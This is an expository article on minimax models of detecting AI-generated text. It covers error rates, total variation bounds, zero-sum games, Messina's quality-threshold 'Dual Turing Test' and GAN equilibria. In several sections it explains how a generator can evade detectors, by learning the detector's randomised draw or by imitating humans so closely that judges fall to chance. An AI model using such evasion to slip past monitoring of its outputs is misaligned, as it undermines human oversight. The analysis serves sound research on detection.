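# Minimax Models of Detection: Quality Thresholds and Worst-Case Guarantees Against a Generator

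## Detection errors, zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

A minimax model of detection describes a contest between two players, a detector and a generator. The detector receives an output, such as an essay, an image or a reply to a question, and labels it as genuine (a person's work, for example) or generated. The generator produces or alters outputs to get them labelled genuine. Much of classical detection theory concerns sources that do not react to the detector, such as radar noise. Generators, or the people who run them, do react, so a detector that did well on old outputs may do badly on outputs made to evade it. The minimax approach is therefore to find the performance a detector can guarantee against the generator's best evasion. It uses statistical hypothesis testing to describe the errors and the theory of zero-sum games to describe the contest.

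### The two errors and the likelihood ratio test

A detector can label a genuine output as generated, which statisticians call a type I error, or label a generated output as genuine, which they call a type II error. Gül (2017) calls these errors false alarms and misses in *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*. The false positive rate is the share of genuine outputs that the detector labels as generated, and the detection rate is the share of generated outputs that it labels as generated.

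Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Their average false positive rate was 61.3%. A detector with that false positive rate on such essays would need a detection rate above 61.3% to do better than random labels.

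Both rates also describe essays whose source is known, but a teacher with a flagged essay has to infer the source from the flag. Schnell works through a detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. Among 10,000 essays of which 1% are generated, it flags about 95 generated essays and about 495 genuine ones, so a flagged essay has only about a 16% chance of being generated. If half of the essays are generated, 95% of the essays it flags are generated. Minimax models usually use the two error rates, or a weighted sum of them, because the proportion of generated essays varies between classrooms while the detector stays the same.

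How well could a detector do if it knew both sources completely? Write P(x) for the probability that the genuine source produces the output x, and G(x) for the probability that the generator produces it. The likelihood ratio G(x)/P(x) measures how strongly x points to the generator, and the likelihood ratio test flags every output whose ratio exceeds some threshold. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021), in *Minimax Robust Detection*, list three goals for which this one test is optimal:

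- The detector wants the smallest weighted sum of the two error rates. The threshold is then 1 divided by the weight on misses.
- The detector knows how common each source is and wants the fewest errors on average. The threshold is then the share of genuine outputs divided by the share of generated ones.
- The detector must keep its false positive rate under a ceiling and wants the highest detection rate that the ceiling allows (the Neyman–Pearson criterion). It then lowers the threshold until the false positive rate reaches the ceiling.

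A toy case with only three possible replies makes this concrete.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine source, P | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Generator, G | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood ratio, G/P | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 |

A detector that flags only reply 3 has a detection rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 20%. If it lowers the threshold to flag reply 2 as well, the rates rise to 80% and 50%. Under a 5% ceiling on false positives, the detector can't flag reply 3 every time, so it flags it at random one time in four. This gives a false positive rate of exactly 5% and a detection rate of 12.5%, the highest any rule can reach under the ceiling. The detector therefore misses seven in eight generated replies, even though the two sources look quite different in the table.

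### Total variation distance and the best accuracy on one output

Total variation distance, TV for short, is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any one event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The link with detection is direct. Let S be the set of outputs that a detector flags. Its detection rate is G(S) and its false positive rate is P(S), so the detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. (A rule that randomises is an average of rules that do not, and the same limit applies.)

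Suppose both sources are equally likely. Accuracy is then half the detection rate plus half the share of genuine outputs that the detector leaves alone:

accuracy = ½ G(S) + ½ (1 − P(S)) = ½ (1 + G(S) − P(S))

The best choice of S makes G(S) − P(S) equal to TV, so the best possible accuracy on a single output is **(1 + TV)/2**.

Schnell reaches the same result by counting errors. For each text x, the ideal detector picks the more likely source, so it errs only when the less likely source produced the text. With equal odds, x adds ½ min{P(x), G(x)} to the average error. These minima sum over all texts to the overlap between the two distributions, which equals 1 − TV, so the smallest possible average error is ½(1 − TV). In the toy case, the overlap is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7, so TV is 0.3 and no detector can exceed 65% accuracy. *Old Bands, New Tracks* (Fauß and Zoubir, 2015) gives the version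 for unequal weights, where the minimum becomes min{P(x), λG(x)} and λ is the weight on misses.

At TV = 0, no detector can do better than guessing. At TV = 1, the ideal detector never errs, but this requires that the two sources have no possible texts in common, a condition that is hard to meet for ordinary prose. Between these extremes, better engineering can bring a detector closer to the best achievable performance but cannot raise that limit, which is set by the overlap between the two sources.

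The formula covers one output, and several outputs can provide far more evidence. If an output shows some feature with probability 0.6 when it is generated and 0.4 when it is genuine, and the detector observes nothing else, TV is 0.2 and the best accuracy is 60%. If the detector instead sees 101 independent outputs from the same source and goes by the majority, it is right about 98% of the time. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the general result that, for any fixed TV above zero between single outputs, the TV between whole samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent outputs grows. A long text is not necessarily a large sample in this sense. Extra text never makes the ideal detector less accurate, as Schnell notes, but the error falls towards zero only under further assumptions about how the two sources differ.

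All these results take P and G as fixed. A generator trying to pass will change G, and will tailor it to the detector's rule if it can learn that rule.

### A game with two rules and two styles

A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss. In *Game Theory, Alive*, Karlin and Peres (2015) represent such a game by a table. Player I picks a row and player II picks a column, neither knowing the other's pick, and player II pays player I the amount in the chosen cell. In a detection game, the payment can be the detection rate if the false positive rate is the same for all the detector's options.

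In this example, a detector has two rules, each of which flags 5% of genuine outputs, and a generator can write in two styles. The cells give the probability of detection.

| | Style 1 | Style 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Rule B | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A player who chooses a single row or column plays a pure strategy. Suppose the detector commits openly to one rule. If it announces rule A, the generator writes in style 2 and the detection rate is 0.3. If it announces rule B, the generator writes in style 1 and the rate is 0.4. The detector therefore does best to announce B, which guarantees a rate of 0.4. This figure is the max-min, the highest of the row minimums.

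If the generator commits first, the detector answers style 1 with rule A and detects 0.9 of the outputs, or answers style 2 with rule B and detects 0.8. The generator therefore does best by choosing style 2, which limits detection to 0.8. This value is the min-max, the smallest of the column maximums. The max-min can never exceed the min-max, because player II cannot hold the payoff below an amount that player I can guarantee. Here the gap between them is wide, so moving second is a large advantage.

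Some games have no such gap, even in pure strategies. If rule B detected style 1 with probability 0.85 instead of 0.4, the cell for rule B and style 2 would be a saddle point, the lowest in its row and the highest in its column. Neither player could gain by changing strategy alone, and both orders of play would lead to 0.8. The original table has no saddle point in pure strategies.

What the detector can do instead is choose its rule at random, with fixed probabilities. This is a mixed strategy. Let it use rule A with probability p:

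- against style 1 the detection rate is 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.5p
- against style 2 the detection rate is 0.3p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.5p

The first expression rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they meet, at p = 0.4, where both equal 0.6. If the generator writes in style 1 with probability q, it faces a detection rate of 0.3 + 0.6q from rule A and 0.8 − 0.4q from rule B. These meet at q = 0.5, again at 0.6. The detector can guarantee a rate of 0.6 and the generator can prevent anything higher, so 0.6 is the value of the game. *Zero-Sum Games* (Endriss, 2024) derives a formula that gives the same result. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, and no saddle point in pure strategies, the value is (ad − bc)/(a − b − c + d), which here is (0.72 − 0.12)/1.0 = 0.6.

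Randomising helps because the two rules are weak against different styles. A generator that knows which rule is in force can choose the style that rule detects less often. The 40/60 mixture detects both styles at the same rate, so the generator gains nothing by choosing one over the other. Running both rules and flagging an output if either fires would usually raise the false positive rate above 5%, making the comparison unfair. Drawing one rule at random keeps the rate at exactly 5%.

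### Who moves first, and what the opponent may see

As Shah explains in lecture slides, max-min is the payoff a player gets by committing first, when the opponent sees that choice before responding. In the two-rule game with pure strategies, the detector secured 0.4 by moving first but could have had at least 0.8 by moving second. Mixed strategies remove this disadvantage. The detector can publish its probabilities, 40% and 60%, and still get 0.6. The lecture notes *NETS 412*, from the University of Pennsylvania course *Algorithmic Game Theory*, present this as a remarkable property of zero-sum games that games with other payoffs generally lack.

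The generator may know the probabilities, but it must not see the draw. Suppose it learns which rule the detector has drawn before it writes. It then writes in style 2 when the draw is A and in style 1 when the draw is B, and the detection rate falls to 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.36. This is lower than the 0.4 that the detector could guarantee by announcing rule B and always using it. Conversely, a detector that could see the generator's draw would detect 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85 of the outputs.

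If the detector draws a rule once and applies it to every output for a year, the generator may work out by trial and error which rule it faces, and can then respond as if it had seen the draw. Drawing again for every output avoids this. The figure of 0.6 is then the share of generated outputs that the detector flags in the long run.

### The minimax theorems

That the two calculations met at 0.6 was no accident. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they meet in every zero-sum game in which each player has finitely many pure strategies. In the notation of Karlin and Peres, A is the table of payments, x holds the probabilities with which player I chooses rows, and y holds the probabilities with which player II chooses columns. The expected payment is xᵀAy, and

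max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = V = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy.

The number V is the value of the game, and a pair of optimal mixed strategies forms a saddle point even when the table has none.

The theorem relies on three conditions. First, each player's set of mixed strategies is convex, which means that any blend of two strategies in the set is also in the set. Second, each set is compact, which with finitely many pure strategies means that it is bounded and includes its boundary. Third, the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities when the other player's are fixed. A set of pure strategies alone is not convex, because it contains no blend of rule A and rule B.

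A text generator has far more than two styles, and its possible output distributions may form a continuum. The usual tool for such cases is Maurice Sion's theorem, from *On General Minimax Theorems* (1958). It assumes two convex sets of strategies, at least one of them compact, but does not require the payoff to be linear. For the player who maximises, the payoff must be quasi-concave: if two strategies both give a payoff of at least c, every blend of them must too. It must also be upper semicontinuous, so that the payoff cannot suddenly drop at the limit of a sequence of improving strategies. For the player who minimises, the payoff must be quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous, which are the mirror-image conditions. Max-min and min-max are then equal (strictly, the supremum of the infima equals the infimum of the suprema, since a player may be able to approach the best strategy but not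 reach it). Accounts differ a little on how much of this was new. Sion states von Neumann's theorem for linear payoffs only, while Kindler and Trost (1989), in *Minimax Theorems for Interval Spaces*, credit von Neumann with the case of continuous quasi-concave and quasi-convex payoffs on the same finite-dimensional sets.

Sion gives an example in which one small violation of the conditions makes the result fail. Each player names a number between 0 and 1. The payoff is 0 if the maximiser's number is below ½ and the minimiser says exactly 0, or if the maximiser's number is ½ or more and the minimiser says exactly 1. Otherwise the payoff is 1. A minimiser who moves second can always get the payoff down to 0, and a maximiser who moves second can always get it up to 1. The only violation is that the payoff jumps in the wrong direction when the maximiser's number reaches ½. Randomising happens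 to restore the result in this game. If the maximiser picks a number from each half with equal probability, and the minimiser says 0 or 1 with equal probability, each secures an expected payoff of ½.

Allowing mixed strategies does not give every game a value. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins. Once one player has announced a mixed strategy, the other can name a number so large that the announced draw will exceed it less than one time in a hundred. Whoever moves second almost always wins, so the game has no value. The strategy sets here have no upper limit, which a compactness condition would rule out.

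Detection problems satisfy the payoff conditions almost automatically. A randomised decision rule assigns each output a probability of being flagged. The false positive rate is the average of these probabilities over genuine outputs, and the detection rate is their average over generated ones, so both rates are linear in the rule and in the distributions. Fauß and colleagues add that randomised rules form a convex set, whereas deterministic rules, which give a yes or no to every output, do not. On the generator's side, convexity holds if the generator may choose at random between any two ways of writing that the model allows. Fauß and Zoubir use Sion's theorem to conclude that if the sets of possible distributions are compact and convex, a minimax test exists, and it is again a likelihood ratio test, computed for the least favourable distributions, the allowed pair that is hardest to tell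 apart. Gül cautions against assuming that min-max equals max-min without checking the sets and the payoff, and points out that a minimax test sometimes exists among randomised rules when none exists among deterministic ones.

### What the guarantee covers

The detector's 40/60 mixture detects 60% of generated outputs however the generator chooses between its two styles, so the guarantee requires no assumptions about the generator's skill or motives. In general, a minimax strategy's expected payoff can vary with the opponent's play. In larger games it can exceed the game's value when the opponent errs, but it can never fall below that value.

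The mixture can detect less than a single rule would against a predictable generator. Suppose the generator always writes in style 2. A detector that knew this would use rule B and detect 80% of the outputs, while the mixture still detects 60%. Fauß and colleagues write that a minimax detector tolerates uncertainty, while adaptive methods try to reduce it. They concede that critics often call the minimax approach too pessimistic, and they think the criticism is sometimes fair. They usually prefer an adaptive method if the detector can estimate the unknown quantities reliably and efficiently. They see the minimax test as the attractive alternative when it can't, or when conditions change too fast for the estimates to keep up.

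The guarantee also covers only the feasible set, meaning the strategies that the model allows the generator. Fauß and colleagues describe choosing this set as a balance, because a set that is too small does not give the promised robustness, while one that is too large makes the worst case so bad that the resulting detector works poorly under ordinary conditions. The two-rule game shows how abruptly the guarantee can fail when the set is too small. If the generator can also use a third style, which rule A detects with probability 0.1 and rule B with probability 0.2, the 40/60 mixture detects that style only 16% of the time. No mixture of the two rules can then guarantee more than 20%, since neither rule detects the third style more often than that.

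## The detection game with a quality threshold

A minimax model of detection must specify which strategies the generator may use. In *Dual Turing Test* (2025), Alberto Messina, a researcher at the Italian broadcaster RAI, limits them by quality. The generator may send any reply that meets a minimum standard and is about as good as the human reply it is paired with. A judge sees the two replies without labels and tries to pick out the machine's. Messina asks what accuracy a judge could guarantee against a fully informed machine that evades detection as well as these rules permit.

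### Reversing the Turing test

The name refers to Alan Turing's imitation game, introduced in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine does well if the interrogator is often wrong. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He left aside what he called "the theory of the game" and assumed that a machine would do best to answer as a person naturally would.

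Walsh (2017) objected in *The Meta-Turing Test* that a test of this kind rewards deception. One of his examples is a chatbot that dodged questions yet convinced a third of its judges in 2014 that it was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Messina instead rewards the judge for identifying the machine. He worries about machines that could spread disinformation or manipulate people before any safeguard reacts, and compares them to tumours that the immune system mistakes for healthy tissue.

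Others had already changed who judges whom. In Watt's *Naive Psychology and the Inverted Turing Test* (1996), the judge is a machine, which passes if it can tell people from machines exactly when a human observer can. Watt wanted to study how observers ascribe minds to others, so the machine had to match human judgement, mistakes included. In Walsh's test, people and machines judge one another, and a machine passes only if people take it for human and it recognises the machines that people recognise. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, make a computer the judge. Rathi, Bergen and Jones point out in *Judging the Judges* that even the ordinary Turing test evaluates the judge as well as the machine.

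All these tests measure judges only against the machines that take part. Messina wants a figure that holds against the best evasion. He acknowledges that engineers had long trained generators and detectors against each other, but without human judges or explicit conditions on quality.

### One round

A round begins with a fresh prompt q. The human responder writes a reply u and the machine writes a reply m. A quality function Q gives every reply a score, and three conditions must hold:

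Q(u) ≥ τ,  Q(m) ≥ τ,  |Q(u) − Q(m)| ≤ δ

The threshold τ is the minimum score for either reply, and δ is the largest permitted gap between the two scores. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10, with τ = 6 and δ = 1. If the human reply scores 8, the machine's reply may score from 7 to 9. If the human reply scores 6.5, the machine's range is 6 to 7.5, because τ excludes scores below 6. A human reply that scores 5 makes the round invalid whatever the machine writes. Messina lists the conditions as a step in each round but gives no procedure for replies that fail them.

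A more recent reversed test shows why a threshold is useful. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gives language models and detection software 557 pairs of transcripts from an earlier experiment. In each pair, one conversation is between two people and the other is between a person and a machine, and the judge has to identify the all-human one. The benchmark sets no minimum quality, and in some pairs the machine is Eliza, a keyword-matching chatbot from the 1960s. The language models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 spotted Eliza every time, but they were right only 59% and 58% of the time when the machine was a newer model instructed to play a particular character. A threshold would exclude the Eliza pairs, which raise these judges' averages.

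The gap condition deals with a giveaway that Turing had already noticed. He discussed the objection that an interrogator could set arithmetic problems, and that the machine "would be unmasked because of its deadly accuracy". He answered that the machine would make deliberate mistakes. Messina excludes any pair in which one reply is far better than the other, so the judge has to identify the machine some other way.

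For a sum, Q can simply record whether the answer is right. For open questions, Messina suggests combining several scores:

- fluency, from the average log-probability that a large language model gives to each word or word fragment
- relevance, from scoring models trained on human ratings
- originality, from measures of diversity or from trained critics
- emotional depth, from models that recognise tone and sentiment
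- factual accuracy, from automated fact-checking
- formal correctness, from comparison with a reference answer

He puts the scores on a common scale but does not specify their weights, and he would set τ and δ using pilot studies or cross-validation.

The gap condition applies only to the combined score. If a human reply gets 5 for fluency and 9 for emotional depth, and a machine reply gets 9 and 5, their averages are equal. The pair satisfies the condition for any δ, but a judge could still use the differences in fluency and depth to tell the replies apart. The condition also allows either reply to score higher. If the machine always wrote slightly better than the person, by less than δ, a judge who could measure Q precisely could identify it. A skilled evader would avoid both patterns. The conditions remove glaring differences in quality, as Messina claims, but they allow small or offsetting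 ones.

### From one round to a guarantee

The test has N rounds. In each one, the judge sees the two replies in an order that hides their source, and a label y, which is 1 or 2, records the position of the machine's reply. The judge is a rule f that takes the pair (r¹, r²) and answers 1 or 2. Its accuracy is the share of rounds it gets right:

Acc(f) = (1/N) × (number of rounds in which f(r¹, r²) = y)

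The feasible set 𝓜 contains every sequence of machine replies (m₁, …, m_N) that meets the quality conditions in all N rounds. The judge looks for the rule with the highest worst-case accuracy over this set:

f* = arg max over f of [ min over (m₁, …, m_N) in 𝓜 of Acc(f) ]

If the worst-case accuracy of f* is at least some target α, the judge can guarantee accuracy of at least α against every sequence in the set. Messina's example is α = 0.70, where guessing would give 0.50. Turing also used 70%, but as the maximum for the interrogator's success rather than the minimum.

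In this formula, prompts come from a prompt space and the judge f receives only the two replies, so it cannot ask its own questions or follow up a suspicious answer, as Turing's interrogator could. The formal game is therefore less interactive than the imitation game, although Messina calls the test interactive.

More rounds do not strengthen the guarantee either; they only make the measured accuracy more precise. The quality conditions apply to each round separately and the judge uses the same rule throughout, so the generator does best by giving its most evasive reply in each round. Because f judges one pair at a time, it cannot pool weak evidence across rounds, as a detector given 101 outputs from one source could.

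### The three phases of prompts

Messina divides the rounds into three phases of equal length, and the judge knows when each new phase begins. The first covers general knowledge and calculation, with prompts such as "Compute 137 times 46". The second covers reasoning and wordplay. A responder might have to compare freedom with responsibility, or explain a proverb about a rolling stone without using the word "stone". The third calls for introspection and empathy. The responder might describe an experience that changed their view of friendship, or say how they would console someone who had lost a family heirloom.

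The game has phases partly so that detection depends on increasingly subtle signs, and partly so that separate results show whether a judge fails on facts, reasoning or emotion. Messina also wants enough rounds in each phase for a statistical test against chance. With 30 rounds in a phase, 20 correct answers would meet the usual 5% standard. Such a result would show that the judge beats guessing against the machine in that trial, a much weaker claim than 70% against every permitted machine.

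The first phase can contribute little to a worst-case guarantee. If people usually answer the multiplication with a bare "6302", a machine can do the same, and the judge can only guess. With 50% accuracy in the first phase, the judge would need to average 80% in the other two to reach 70% overall. Messina presents this phase as a baseline, so he may not expect much detection there. Yet he proposes extra calibration rounds if the judge's worst-case accuracy in either of the first two phases falls below a threshold such as 80%. Organisers could not observe worst-case accuracy directly, because a trial shows only the judge's accuracy against the replies given in that trial.

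Messina calls the third phase a stringent test because machines often struggle to convey genuine feeling or to construct a coherent personal story. But human interrogators were right only 54.6% of the time in the live Turing tests that supplied the transcripts for the benchmark by Hager and colleagues. When the machine was told to play an introverted college student, they were right only 39.9% of the time, so they usually took the machine for the person. This evidence is indirect, because these open conversations did not use Messina's prompts or quality conditions.

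Messina's judge doesn't have to be a person, though, because the formula allows any rule f. GPTZero, a commercial detector, picked the right transcript in 89% of the same pairs when it was given only the lines of the party being tested. But the machines in those conversations were set up to convince human interrogators, not to evade GPTZero.

### What the note defines and what it proves

Messina promises "provable worst-case guarantees", but his note contains no theorem that supplies one. He does not calculate the value of the game for any choice of prompts, quality function and generator, and he gives no lower or upper bound on it. His central statement is conditional: if the value is at least α, then f* detects the machine at a rate of at least α. This is true by the definition of the maximum and the minimum. The figure of 0.70 illustrates a target, and the note gives no reason to think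 that any judge can reach it. (There is an argument that no judge can, if the feasible set includes a perfect imitator.)

The definition is still useful because it makes clear what a proof would need. Proving a guarantee of 70% would require specifying a judge and showing that no permitted way of replying brings its accuracy below 70%. Refuting the guarantee would require specifying only one permitted way of replying that holds every judge below 70%. High accuracy against a few existing language models would neither prove nor refute it. Messina then turns the game into a training procedure for language models, but that procedure only approximates the game and does not supply the missing bound.

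The formula also needs a small correction before anyone could prove much about it. As written, it counts correct answers in one series of rounds whose hidden order is already fixed. If the machine's reply always came first, a judge who always answered "1" would score 100% without reading anything. A sensible guarantee must be about expected accuracy, averaged over the random order of the replies and over the possible prompts and human replies.

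### Randomised judges and generators

Messina's judge is a fixed rule, and his generator chooses a fixed sequence of replies. The minimax theorem does not apply with these strategies alone, and the order of play can matter a lot.

Suppose people answer a prompt with reply A 30% of the time, B 30% and C 40%, and all three replies are equally good. The machine can write A or B but not C, a restriction that goes beyond Messina's quality conditions. A judge who sees C next to another reply knows that a person wrote C. If both replies are the same, the judge can only guess. The remaining pairs have one A and one B, and for these a judge who goes by content alone can either always say the machine wrote A or always say it wrote B.

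| Judge's accuracy | Machine writes A | Machine writes B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge blames A | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Judge blames B | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The top left cell is the sum of three parts. When the machine writes A, the person writes C 40% of the time, which adds 0.40 to the judge's accuracy. The person writes A 30% of the time, and guessing then adds 0.15. The person writes B the remaining 30% of the time, and a judge who blames A gains the full 0.30.

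A judge who commits to one of these rules can guarantee an accuracy of only 0.55, while a generator that commits to one reply cannot keep accuracy below 0.85. Both can do better by randomising. If the judge blames A and B equally often, accuracy is 0.70 whichever reply the generator sends, and the same is true if the generator sends A and B equally often, whichever reply the judge blames. The value of this game is therefore 0.70, which is also Messina's target.

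(A deterministic judge could also reach 0.70 here by always naming the first reply when it sees an A and a B, because the random order then works as a coin. That coin is always fair, however, and other games need other odds, as the two-rule game did with its 40/60 mixture.)

The original strategy sets are not convex, since neither contains blends of its members. Both become convex if the judge can answer "1" with some probability for each pair and the generator can use a policy, which assigns probabilities to the possible replies. Any blend of two policies is another policy, and if both send only replies that meet the quality conditions, so does the blend. If prompts and replies also have a maximum length, there are finitely many of each and finitely many deterministic judges. Expected accuracy is linear in each player's probabilities, so von Neumann's theorem then applies and the game has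 a value.

The policy must also take account of the human reply's score, Q(u). Messina writes the machine's reply as m = M(q), which depends only on the prompt, but the gap condition compares that reply's score with Q(u). A reply chosen without Q(u) may exceed the allowed gap δ. The model must therefore either make Q(u) an input to the policy or restrict the machine to replies that satisfy the condition for every possible human reply.

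None of this makes a deterministic judge's guarantee invalid. In the example, a judge who always blames A really does secure 0.55.

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) gives a later formal version of the Turing test in which every player is a randomised protocol. The judge converses with one unknown party, which is equally likely to be the genuine target or an imitator. The imitator passes if the judge is right with probability at most ½ + ε, for a small margin ε. This definition concerns a particular judge. The stronger requirement of fooling every judge would mean comparing the two parties' responses in every possible context, which Mitropolsky and colleagues consider impossible to test well because there can be infinitely many contexts. They set no quality threshold, and their survey of related work does not mention Messina,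 whose note seems to have drawn no published reply or follow-up.

### Complete knowledge of the feasible set

Messina himself warns that minimax bounds assume idealised models and complete knowledge of 𝓜, whereas real systems operate under uncertainty and may not match the model. He calls for approximate guarantees, statistical confidence bounds and practical stress tests to narrow this gap. He also writes that no fixed detector can anticipate every new form of evasion. That claim is compatible with a guarantee for a fixed judge only if the new evasions lie outside the set the guarantee covers.

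The three-reply example shows how much depends on the set, because the 70% accuracy depends on the machine being unable to write C. Suppose a new version of the machine always writes C, while the judge still treats C as proof of a human author. The judge is then wrong whenever the person writes A or B, which is 60% of the time, and has to guess when both replies are C. Accuracy falls from 70% to 20%. Messina's quality conditions would not prevent this, because C is as good a reply as A or B.

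## The argument that a perfect imitator holds every detector to chance

Messina's conditions require the machine's reply to be good enough and close in quality to the human reply. The human reply meets both conditions, because in any valid round it scores at least τ and its quality gap from itself is zero. A generator that can answer exactly as people do is therefore in the feasible set, and no judge can do better than guess against it. Messina does not make this argument. It follows from his definitions if we also assume that a fair coin decides the order of the replies and that the judge may randomise, neither of which his note states.

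### Deriving the value of the game

The feasible set 𝓜 includes the sequence of human replies (u₁, …, u_N). If the machine sends these, the judge sees two identical replies in every round, so any rule is right half the time on average.

A real machine can't usually see the person's reply before it writes its own, but it doesn't need to. Suppose it draws a fresh reply from the distribution of human replies to the same prompt, restricted to replies with the same score as u. The quality gap is zero again. For any two texts a and b, the person is now exactly as likely to write a while the machine writes b as the other way round. The judge's accuracy on every pair is therefore ½, whatever rule the judge uses. (If it drew instead from all human replies within δ of that score, the reply with the rarer score would come from the person slightly more often than from the machine, which a judge could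 exploit.)

So the generator can hold the judge's accuracy to ½. The judge can guarantee ½ against any generator by tossing a coin. The value of the game is therefore exactly ½ for every τ and δ, so no judge can guarantee Messina's example figure of 0.70.

The argument depends on one premise, that the generator can imitate. Messina's conditions restrict only the quality of replies, not what a machine can write, so his feasible set includes a perfect imitator whether or not anyone can build one.

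A perfect imitator has TV = 0, so a detector that labels single outputs with a 1% false positive rate catches only 1% of generated outputs.

### The same equilibrium in generative adversarial networks

Machine learning has a well-known game with the same solution. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a design that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, two neural networks train against each other. One generates outputs such as images. The other, the discriminator, gives each output x a number D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is genuine. The discriminator tries to maximise the following payoff and the generator tries to minimise it:

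(average of ln D(x) over genuine outputs) + (average of ln(1 − D(x)) over generated outputs)

A discriminator that always answers ½, the equivalent of tossing a coin, gets a payoff of ln ½ + ln ½ = −1.386 against any generator. A discriminator that varies its answers can do better whenever G differs from P. Each output x contributes P(x) ln D(x) + G(x) ln(1 − D(x)) to the payoff, and this sum is largest when D(x) = P(x)/(P(x) + G(x)). In the toy case that introduced the likelihood ratio, the best answers for the three replies are 5/7, 1/2 and 2/7, which raise the payoff to −1.253. If G equals P, the best answer is ½ for every output, and the payoff is again −1.386. At the equilibrium, therefore, the generated distribution equals the data distribution, and the discriminator cannot tell them apart.

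The GAN result also depends on the generator being able to imitate the data perfectly. It identifies the generator's best strategy but doesn't show that any particular generator can achieve it. A network may be too small to reproduce the data, and training in small alternating steps may never reach the equilibrium.

### Pairs of replies and the ROC curve

If a generator comes close to human writing without matching it, the best accuracy a judge can achieve on pairs is a quantity familiar from the study of single-output detectors.

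Most detectors score each output and flag those that score above some threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under the curve is ½ for a detector that ignores the text and 1 for one that separates the sources perfectly.

A judge can use the same scores on pairs by naming the higher-scoring reply as the machine's and guessing when the scores are equal. If the threshold is set at the score of one human reply, the detection rate is the probability that a machine reply scores higher, which is also the probability that the judge is right about a pair containing that human reply. Repeating this for all human replies moves the threshold evenly through every false positive rate from 0 to 1. The judge's accuracy is therefore the average height of the curve, which is the area under it.

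The best score to use is the likelihood ratio. For two replies a and b, the probability that the machine wrote a and the person wrote b is G(a)P(b), and the probability of the reverse is G(b)P(a). The first is larger exactly when G(a)/P(a) is larger than G(b)/P(b). The best accuracy on an unlabelled pair therefore equals the area under the ROC curve of the likelihood ratio test, which is the largest area any detector can reach. (This treats the two replies as independent once the prompt is fixed, and it ignores the gap condition, which links them.)

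In the toy case, the curve passes through detection rates of 50% and 80% at false positive rates of 20% and 50%, respectively. The area under it is 0.695. The machine's reply has the higher ratio in 55% of pairs, and the ratios are equal in 29%. Counting each tie as half gives the same figure, 0.55 + 0.29/2 = 0.695. With only one output to label, the best accuracy was 0.65.

### How total variation limits the area

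Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on this area for any detector:

area ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The proof is geometric. The detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. In the unit square, the ROC curve therefore stays on or below a line that starts at height TV on the left edge and rises at 45 degrees to the top edge. The line cuts off a right triangle in the top left corner whose two short sides have length 1 − TV. The triangle's area is (1 − TV)²/2, so the area under the ROC curve is at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2.

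Because the area equals the accuracy on pairs, the bound also limits Messina's judge. If TV is 0.1, no judge can exceed an accuracy of 0.595. A judge can reach 0.70 only if TV is at least 1 − √0.6, or about 0.225. A guarantee of 0.70 therefore requires every feasible generator's distribution to be at least that far from the human distribution.

A distance of 0.225 is necessary for 0.70 but may not be sufficient. At some threshold the best detector's detection rate exceeds its false positive rate by exactly TV. Straight lines from that point to the two ends of the curve enclose an area of ½ + TV/2, and the best curve never falls below them. The best accuracy on pairs therefore always lies between two limits:

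| TV | Lower limit, ½ + TV/2 | Upper limit, ½ + TV − TV²/2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.595 |
| 0.225 | 0.613 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.995 |

The three-reply game is at the lower limit. Its machine writes A and B equally often and never writes C, so its TV from the human replies is 0.4, and the judge scores 0.70. Sadasivan and colleagues construct a generator at the upper limit. It never writes the most common human texts, which together make up a fraction TV of human writing, and with probability TV it writes something no person would write. The judge can then identify both the texts that only people write and the texts that only the machine writes.

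A detector can also have high accuracy on pairs and still make too many errors for practical use. For plagiarism cases, Sadasivan and colleagues consider a false positive rate below 1% and a detection rate above 90%. Meeting both requires a total variation distance above 0.89, which means the two distributions overlap by less than 11%.

One objection to the bound is that language models make random choices with a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that expands a short seed into a long sequence of numbers that look random. For a given seed length, the possible outputs form a tiny set that human text would almost never fall in. Strictly speaking, TV is then close to 1 and the bound rules out nothing. Sadasivan and colleagues, who attribute this objection to John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, answer that a detector could exploit the difference only by recognising members of that set,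 which no efficient algorithm can do if the pseudorandom generator is sound. For detectors that run in a feasible amount of time, they recover the same bound with a negligible extra term, so the imitation argument still gives a value of ½ plus a negligible amount.

### More samples from the same source

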